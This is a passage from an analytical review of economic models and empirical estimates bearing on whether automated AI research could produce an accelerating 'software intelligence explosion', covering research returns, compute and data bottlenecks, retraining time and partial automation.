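The estimated r of 0.83 is still only a little over one standard error below 1. The chess data do show that more testing went with faster progress, while the data for the US economy could not establish a comparable link. But the chess input is a count of experiments rather than people, so the data are a doubtful guide to what extra researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of computing.

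### Estimates for AI software

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had much less data, usually a single average growth rate over ten or twenty years. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range for r was deliberately wide, with 90 per cent of the probability between about 0.03 and 37. They measured research input by the number of different people who had published papers in the field.

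With one observation per field, this method is unlikely to catch the kind of error that the chess data revealed. For image recognition, it gives an r of 1.44 and simple division gives 1.45, but both numbers come from the same two growth rates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the approach to language models, using the number of published papers as the input. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest and the only one whose 90 per cent interval lies entirely above 1.

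A second approach uses OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and compute spending at 1.3. Weighting these by their rough shares of the research budget, one third and two thirds, gives growth in research input of 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year, and dividing this by input growth gives an r of roughly 0.96. This approach avoids counting papers, but it assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate.

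Eth and Davidson start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, giving most weight to image recognition. They add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers. Close to half of the families of algorithms in the underlying study had hardly improved, so a few more like them would have pulled the median down towards zero.

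They then allow up to a doubling of r for improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency does not capture. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they are large enough to change the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2 in a later simulation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

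| Estimate | What improved | Measure of research input | Central r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
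| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | About 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 | Not given |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, fixed hardware | Several | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | Growth in research inputs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

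The ranges are 90 per cent intervals for Erdil and colleagues and for Ho and Whitfill, a 95 per cent interval for Tadepalli, and a best guess for Eth and Davidson. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Several rows rely on the same measurements of efficiency growth, so the rows are not independent.

Those measurements alone can move r across the threshold. Dividing each of the previous section's estimates of algorithmic progress by OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85 gives an r of about 0.5 if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, 1.1 if 2.5-fold, 1.3 if threefold and 2.7 if tenfold.

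The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio, and they affect how quickly progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues average the central values from Ho and Whitfill's three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, as in the earlier illustration with random discoveries, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, whereas duplicated work would make the rate less than double. Erdil and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval of 0.29 to 6.0 for λ in image recognition.

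With the same r of 1.39 and a λ of 0.5, the tenfold speed-up would take about 44 months instead. It would also require efficiency to rise about 15 million-fold, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation, and might run into physical limits first. The forecast of a year and a half therefore depends heavily on λ, which the data barely constrain.

### Thorstad's objection and the reply

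David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses the historical record to argue against accelerating growth. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that Moore's law held only because the industry kept adding researchers. Self-improving AI would have to overcome the same trend. He also thinks sustained acceleration is such an unusual claim that its defenders need strong evidence, and he finds none.

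Eth and Davidson reply that automation changes where the researchers come from. In the past, better technology did not produce proportionately more people to work on it. Once AI does the research, every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Progress will then accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as the difficulty rises more slowly than the workforce.

Thorstad is right that β has been positive wherever researchers have measured it, so automation alone does not imply an explosion. If AI software research had the same returns as research across the US economy, progress would slow down even with full automation, because each doubling would require about nine times as many researchers and supply only twice as many.

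The reply is right that falling research productivity does not settle the matter by itself. Moore's law, the sceptics' favourite example, has an r of about 5. Davidson has estimated a similar value for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, though he and Eth think it may be too high. These returns would be more than enough for acceleration if chips could design and build their successors without any other input. But chip-making also needs factories and equipment, and the reply does not answer this part of the sceptical argument. The reply holds only if the workforce grows in step with the technology and r stays above 1 when hardware stops growing, and no past industry has met both conditions.

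Even if Thorstad is right about acceleration, progress could be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which r is 0.7, λ is 1 and full automation has already shortened the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in less than a year.

### Counting researchers

Every estimate of r needs a figure for research input, and it is often unclear whose work should count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, which has a long record. They gave up because the fall came from research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other things, and they could not combine all that research into one series.

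In AI, it is also hard to decide which research to count. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which owe much to work on image recognition. A count of language papers misses that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff misses the academic research that OpenAI draws on. But including all of computer vision would add thousands of papers that have nothing to do with language.

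The choice of which researchers to count affects r. Narrow measures usually grow faster because they start from a lower base, and faster growth in researchers gives a lower r. If efficiency grows at 1.1 a year and only the staff of one laboratory are counted, growing at 0.85, r is about 1.3. If a wider community is counted, growing at, say, 0.3, r is about 3.7. Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would probably raise their estimates for this reason.

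Headcounts also treat all researchers as equal. If a field doubles its staff by hiring less experienced people, its research effort less than doubles, so headcounts make r look lower than it is. Researchers may also join a field because it is advancing quickly, in which case progress is partly causing the growth in staff. Economists would normally correct for this by finding something that changed the number of researchers without affecting progress in any other way, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable example for chess.

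### Progress that came with more compute

Between 2012 and 2025, AI researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. If some of their discoveries depended on it, dividing efficiency growth by the growth in researchers attributes progress to people that hardware made possible. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upwards. The work on scale-dependent algorithms also showed that some of the measured gains appear only in large models. Researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale as soon as they had enough computing power to reach it. Fixed hardware would prevent them from moving to new scales.

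Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which compute accounts for two thirds of the effect of research input and stops growing. Only the remaining third then responds to a larger AI workforce, so their estimates of r have to be divided by three. The highest falls from about 1.9 to about 0.6, which leaves all of them below 1.

Eth and Davidson make a much smaller reduction, of roughly half, because they expect AI researchers to find ways around the compute shortage. They argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that careful researchers can learn more from small experiments. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern how well labour can replace compute, and past values of r provide almost no evidence about that.

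### Beyond the range of past data

Economists developed and tested the Jones law on inputs and outputs that grew by a few per cent a year, but an AI workforce could grow by orders of magnitude in a year. With λ = 0.5, the equation implies that 10,000 times as much research labour makes discoveries 100 times as fast from the first day. It also implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take weeks and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of the technology limits how much extra research can help. His version is more realistic, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

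r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can automate research. Training such a system will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

How quickly r falls on the way to the limit matters as much as where it starts. Suppose λ stays at 0.5 and r starts at 1.2 but drops by 0.05 with every doubling of efficiency. Then r reaches 1 after four doublings, when efficiency is 16 times as high and the growth rate has risen by only about 16 per cent. If r starts at 2 and drops at the same pace, growth accelerates for 20 doublings, and efficiency rises about a million-fold. The estimates in the table are averages over years of past progress, and none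 of them measures how fast r is falling.

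## Compute, data and training time as bottlenecks

In a software intelligence explosion, the AI workforce would grow while the hardware stayed the same. The extra researchers' contribution would depend on how well research labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### Two inputs in one formula

Research effort, F, comes from research labour, L, which people or AI can supply, and from experimental compute, E. The constant-elasticity production function combines them:

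F = [γE^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and F replaces R in the Jones law. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = E^γ L^(1−γ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input caps F.

Suppose that labour rises 1,000-fold, compute stays fixed at 1 and the weights are equal. At σ = 2, s is ½, so the formula averages the square roots of 1 and 1,000 to get 16.3, then squares it, and effort rises 266-fold. At σ = 1, effort rises by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. At σ = 0.5, s is −1, so the formula averages 1 and 0.001, then inverts the result, and effort rises just under 2-fold.

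| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.91 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out how this changes the condition for lasting acceleration once AI does the research. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights and 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds. The latter is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, more labour eventually stops helping, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, that is, if each discovery makes the next one easier. But if β were negative, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an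 explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

With σ below 1, the growth rate can still rise for a while, as long as r times the elasticity of research effort to labour is above 1. With equal weights, that elasticity starts at one half and falls as labour becomes more plentiful. If r is 3, the growth rate stops rising after labour has grown about fivefold at σ = 0.7 and 32-fold at σ = 0.83. If r is 1.2, the growth rate never rises at either value of σ.

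### What wages and chip prices reveal

Suppose that wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. A firm that wants to keep its costs down will then use more compute per researcher, and under the formula the increase is σ per cent. Anyone who knows a firm's wages, compute prices, staff and experimental compute can therefore estimate σ from

log(E/L) = σ × log(wage/price of compute) + constant.

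Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023–2024). They took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each firm was probably using. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

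The first model uses the formula unchanged and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and the firms raised their compute per employee by more than the change in relative prices. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of experiments would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

In the second model, useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. It replaces experimental compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, xE/T, where T is the compute used to train the firm's models and x is the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, x is 1,000. By this measure, experiments became more expensive, because models grew faster than compute prices fell. Their price rose faster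 than wages, yet firms did not shift towards labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow negative values, so Whitfill and Wu read this as a σ of about 0. At σ = 0, F depends only on the scarcer input, so extra researchers add nothing if experiments are scarce.

Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each model. The data for the first are better. However, if the first model were correct, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate of σ, but it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about 0.

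This test is weaker than it looks because of how they measured experimental compute. They took one ratio from a press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every firm in every year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the first model. In the second model, however, a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. That model also controls for training compute, so only variation in headcount is left to explain. The estimate of 0 therefore shows little more than that firms with a given amount of training compute did not employ fewer people when labour became relatively more expensive. These were young companies hiring as fast as they could, and the headcounts include sales and office staff.

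The ratio of experimental to training compute is also uncertain. The earlier figure, that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, comes from Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues report similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. A 90 per cent share means nine units of experimental compute for every unit of final training compute, which is 27 times the one third of a unit in Whitfill and Wu's data. The two sources may separate research from training differently. A large share for experiments shows that companies value them highly, but σ can't be inferred from it, because firms would also buy a lot of compute if it were a cheap substitute for people.

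The first model is also sensitive to its price data. Its estimate stays well above 1 if the sample leaves out 2024 or includes only DeepMind, and it falls to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020. With a different calculation of compute prices, it falls to 0.89, only about one standard error below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 325 times the initial research effort, too high to matter much early on. The second model gives values near or below 0 in all these checks. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right, since the answer depends on the choice of model, and data from four firms with steadily falling compute prices give little basis for choosing between the two.

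### Whether research can adapt

Tom Davidson argued against a tight compute limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), some months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. He was responding to Epoch AI, which had taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold. The fivefold limit calculated above for r = 3 is consistent with Epoch's conclusion.

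Davidson's main reply is that such values of σ imply an implausibly low maximum speed for software progress. At a σ of about 0.7, an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. At a σ near 0, they would not speed it up at all. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and doubts even one below 30. Perfect AI researchers could get more from the same compute by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping failing runs early and choosing better experiments, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to get more from its machines.

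Davidson also doubts that the manufacturing estimates apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an AI workforce could grow by many orders of magnitude. Most of the estimates also cover short periods, and σ tends to be higher over longer ones because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory could take decades to do this, but Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

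Davidson concludes from this that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He says the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that it matters somewhat earlier, since a 1,000-fold rise in labour gives 32 times the research effort at σ = 1 but only 10 times at 0.83. His range also depends on judgements about the top speed, so someone who finds a maximum of six believable has no reason to accept it. He gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

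### Small experiments and large models

If better algorithms let developers train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, as Eth and Davidson put it, every researcher with a laptop could experiment on such models. So the number of experiments can grow even without more hardware. This helps only if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain informative. If experiments must use near-frontier models, better algorithms improve the experimental models and the full-size model by the same factor, and a laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before on the same hardware.

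Researchers might avoid the problem by predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a constant x of 1,000 affects neither σ nor the condition for an explosion. It lets researchers run more experiments at the start, but to keep easing the limit they would need to learn from ever smaller fractions of a full run. Predicting how a known method will scale is also easier than finding out whether a new method will still help at full size, and some of the most valuable past improvements worked much better in large models than in small ones.

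Davidson argues from history that algorithmic progress does not depend on near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If they had been the limiting input, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, the number would fall by about 27 per cent a year. But it may not have fallen inside the leading companies, which have taken a growing share of the chips. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, OpenAI had enough experimental compute in 2024 to repeat its final training runs nine times. A series showing how that number has changed at any one company would test the argument directly, but nobody has published one.

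Developers could also turn to research that needs few large experiments, such as better prompting or better software around a finished model. Davidson notes that progress needs only one workable route to more capable AI, whereas the production function treats experiments as an input to every route. In the extreme case, AI systems doing the research could work through a small network's calculations step by step instead of running it. But these systems also run on chips, and this would almost certainly use more computing power than the experiment it replaced.

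### Measuring σ directly

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill proposed settling the dispute with experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one design, in which a company gives its research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compares their progress. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the price data. The experiment would be expensive, but using AI agents in place of human researchers would reduce the cost. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answer about doubling both gives λ, which researchers need to interpret the other two answers.

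Doubling labour is a weak test, though. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 46 per cent at σ = 2, 41 per cent at σ = 1 and 33 per cent at σ = 0.5. No manager's guess is precise enough to tell these apart, although it could rule out a σ near 0. Ten times the labour would multiply effort by 4.3, 3.2 or 1.8 respectively, and a well-run experiment might distinguish these. Few companies could give a randomly chosen team ten times as many people, but they could give it ten times as many AI agents, if the agents can do most of the team's work.

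### Data

Data could limit progress in similar ways. In an essay, Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality (how well it demonstrates a skill) and its coverage (which skills appear in it). Quantity is the least worrying of the three for the software loop, because better algorithms usually get the same result from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data set in every experiment.

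Data quality may be harder to maintain. Companies have improved training data by filtering out poor text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Both methods rely on skill that people already have. Once AI is better than the best experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, either by thinking at length about each one or by constructing hard problems whose answers it can check. This is possible because checking is often easier than solving, but it uses scarce compute. If Millidge is right that better data explain much of the measured progress in algorithms, projections based on that progress are too optimistic about progress beyond the human level.

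AI research would itself create the coverage problem. Today's models learned about the transformer from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs, and they need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. If AI invents a successor to the transformer, there will be no such literature about it. The AI could then be worse at research with its own invention than with the old method. Forethought calls the extra work needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax". Developers could generate many varied examples of the new technique in use, or find training methods that need fewer examples.

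Forethought concludes that these problems would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each doubling of efficiency takes 50 per cent longer, each can still be shorter than the last. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the slowdown factor stays constant. With the earlier values of r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 94 per cent as long as the one before, so a slowdown factor that grew by only 6 per cent with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. Training data has been approaching expert quality in many fields without an obvious slowdown, which is some evidence that the effect is small.

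A shortage of data may do more to delay the start of an intelligence explosion. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers decide what to try next. To automate research, companies may have to record their staff at work or build practice tasks for each part of the job. Forethought considers such a delay plausible.

### Training time

A new frontier model takes about three months to train before it can help with research. The work on generation times showed that a fixed minimum for this delay rules out growth to infinity in finite time. But developers can shorten the delay. Eth and Davidson suggest that if better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model.

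The calculation assumes that each training run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1. If the first run takes M months, an unlimited number of runs takes M/(1 − k) months in total. With a first run of two months, that is 20 months for k = 0.9 and 8 months for k = 0.75. In the second case, the eighth run takes about eight days. Efficiency also has to improve fast enough to allow both shorter runs and better models, so r must still be above 1.

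How much retraining slows the acceleration depends on when training runs start getting shorter. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates very roughly that efficiency must double five times for software progress to become twice as fast. Training must also become twice as fast, which takes a sixth doubling. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 89 per cent as long as the last instead of 87 per cent, and the whole acceleration takes about a fifth longer.

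This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while training still takes months. The table gives the time until efficiency goes to infinity in the equations.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
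| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. If the first training run takes 100 days, the process takes less than ten months only under extreme assumptions. These times may be too short, because in the simulation developers can keep improving one model, but a new design may require starting from scratch. They may also be too long, because the simulation leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or cheaper inference.

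Halving the compute for a training run halves its duration only if developers can keep the same number of chips busy on the smaller job. If they cannot divide the work among that many chips, training time falls more slowly than compute, and Davidson accepts that retraining could then slow an intelligence explosion much more than his estimates suggest.

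## Partial automation and the tasks left to humans

The conditions for acceleration in the previous two sections assume that AI already does all the research. If AI ever reaches that point, it will probably do so gradually, and until then people will do the tasks it can't. Those tasks could slow research overall, much as a shortage of experiments could.

### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divided production into many tasks. Machines do a share of the tasks that rises over time, and people do the rest. Total output follows the same kind of formula as research effort in the previous section, with tasks as the inputs and σ, the elasticity of substitution, below 1. This makes every task essential, so however productive machines become at their tasks, total output can't exceed a ceiling that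 depends on the tasks left to people. Growth can still explode in this model if AI takes over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas.

Economists call such tasks weak links. If a task accounts for 2 per cent of an economy's costs and σ is 0.5, making that task free and unlimited would raise total output by only about 2 per cent.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks AI may well speed up economic growth, but only after it has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

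Jones and Tonetti (2026) offer some historical support in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved as they actually did, about 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Automation raised growth mostly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster. However, the estimate assumes that σ is well below 1, and it depends on a record of which tasks firms automated in which year. Jones and Tonetti compiled this record, a measurement they call heroic, by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

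In one set of simulations, growth would not become infinite until around 2060 even if the whole economy automated as quickly as the computer industry has. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' large ones to the weight economists give to weak links.

Research also consists of tasks, so the same reasoning applies to it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

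### Capability and efficiency as separate quantities

Tadepalli uses a similar division to ask when a software intelligence explosion could start from partly automated research. He objects that the Jones law adds all research labour into one total. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

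In his model, capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output per unit of inference compute on those tasks, so doing an automated task better counts as higher efficiency. Both terms have narrower meanings here than in earlier sections. The human staff, L, and the stock of inference compute are fixed. Multiplying that compute by efficiency gives AI labour, X, measured in human-researcher equivalents.

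If a company assigns people and AI to the tasks where they help most, its research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

This holds until AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread thinly over them. People then return to some of the automated tasks, and R is L + X. With σ = 0.5 and L = 1, the formula simplifies to R = 1/(α²/X + (1 − α)²). The table gives research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone.

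| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | 100 times the staff | 10,000 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 101 | 9,921 | 1,000,000 |

As efficiency rises, a company moves to the right along a row. If AI can do only half of the tasks, having 100 times as much AI labour as human labour quadruples research output, and adding more AI labour has almost no effect. In general, the tasks left to humans cap research output at L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

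As AI becomes more capable, a company moves down a column. With 100 times as much AI labour as human staff, going from automating 90 per cent of tasks to 99 per cent nearly doubles output, but going to 99.9 per cent adds nothing, because AI can do more kinds of work but there is no more AI labour to do it. Progress also slows for any research workforce of fixed size, because ideas get harder to find.

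To turn this into a condition for acceleration, Tadepalli lets both quantities depend on a general level of AI technology, A, which grows according to the Jones law and has no natural unit. A rise of 1 per cent in A raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks left to humans by μ per cent. A software intelligence explosion then requires two things:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1, and

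capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Efficiency returns are a version of r that counts doublings of AI labour, and capability returns count doublings of the ceiling. The smaller of the two determines what happens in the long run, so with capability returns of 3 and efficiency returns of 0.9, progress eventually slows.

The share of tasks left to humans never reaches zero in this model. Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised full automation as the route to explosive growth, but here growth becomes explosive if the human share keeps shrinking quickly. This is useful for forecasting because the speed of automation can be observed before automation is complete.

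### From time horizons to an automated share

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore infers the speed of automation from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and he weights each task by the hours it takes a person.

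He also needs to know how research hours are divided between short and long tasks. For tasks longer than four hours, he assumes a Pareto tail, meaning the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the remaining human work by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4, so it automates about 60 per cent of what was left. If people start with 100 hours of work that AI can't do, three successive doublings leave them with about 40, 16 and 6.6 hours.

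The returns follow from growth rates, as r did. METR's horizon has been growing at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that to software. He sets σ at 0.61 and puts the growth of research staff at 0.86 a year and of efficiency at 0.92. Then

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5, and

efficiency returns = 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07.

The first figure is 3.45 before rounding, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The interval for efficiency returns is 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold at the central estimates, but efficiency returns would fall to 1 if efficiency growth were only about 6 per cent slower.

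The capability estimate has more room for error, though its inputs are weak. The value of k comes from 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times, and only 15 of those took longer than four hours. If Tadepalli instead fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work. Data on real open-source programming give a k of 1.87, which means each doubling automates 73 per cent of the remaining work.

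There is no direct estimate of σ between AI and human researchers either, so Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. Lowering k to 0.52 reduces capability returns to about 1.4, and lowering σ to 0 has almost the same effect. Neither change alone prevents an explosion, but together they reduce capability returns to about 0.5.

### Half of the simulations

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values for the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The median for capability returns was 2.01, below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below his preferred values than above them.

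Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, measured as variance across draws, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did.

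The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices give different shares. He stresses that the figure is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. His average for efficiency growth gives half the weight to falling inference prices and a sixth to each of three estimates based on training. Two of these are close to 1 a year, and the third is the estimate of 0.09 for improvements that help models of every size equally.

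If he had left out the low estimate and split its weight between the other two, central efficiency returns would have risen to about 1.24. With the same spread, the efficiency condition would then have held in nearly 70 per cent of draws instead of 56. Using only the low estimate would have reduced efficiency returns to 0.1 and practically ruled out an explosion. The low estimate arguably deserves more weight, because fixed hardware would rule out gains that need larger training runs.

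A simulation also can't account for errors in the model itself. The finding that efficiency is the weaker condition is more robust than the 49 per cent figure, because staff growth affects both returns and cancels out when they are compared. But the finding still depends on converting horizons into a share of research.

### Short tasks that are hard, and long ones that are missing

That conversion uses the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, which casts doubt on this measure. Deciding which hypothesis to test, Charles Jones's example, may also take a researcher only a few minutes, yet it could be one of the last tasks that AI learns to do well. If the remaining weak links are short tasks, a longer horizon is little help in estimating how many are left.

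The formula also gives odd results for current models. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74 per cent of the hours in METR's measured tasks. If all AI research had the same distribution, a 16-hour horizon, which is METR's minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, would leave only about 12 per cent of research hours to people.

That horizon is for a 50 per cent success rate, however. Horizons for 80 per cent success have been four to six times shorter, and a horizon of four hours or less would leave people with at least 74 per cent of the work. The automated share therefore depends heavily on how reliable AI has to be before a company stops using people for a task. Tadepalli needs only the share's growth rate, which avoids this problem as long as the Pareto tail holds. But the longest task in his sample took 18.5 hours, so it includes no months-long research projects. If such projects make up much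 of the work, k could be well below 1.31.

Constant elasticities are another strong assumption, because they imply that each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, however little is left. If AI could never do the last 1 per cent of research, capability returns would eventually fall to zero, which rules out a software intelligence explosion as Tadepalli defines it. The ceiling on research output would still be about 134,000 times the output of the human staff with σ = 0.61, and 100 times with σ = 0. The two conditions describe the very long run, so a company could speed up enormously without meeting both.

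Tadepalli's model includes the compute to run AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments. A draw in which both conditions hold therefore shows that a shortage of researchers would not stop the acceleration, but a shortage of experiments still could.

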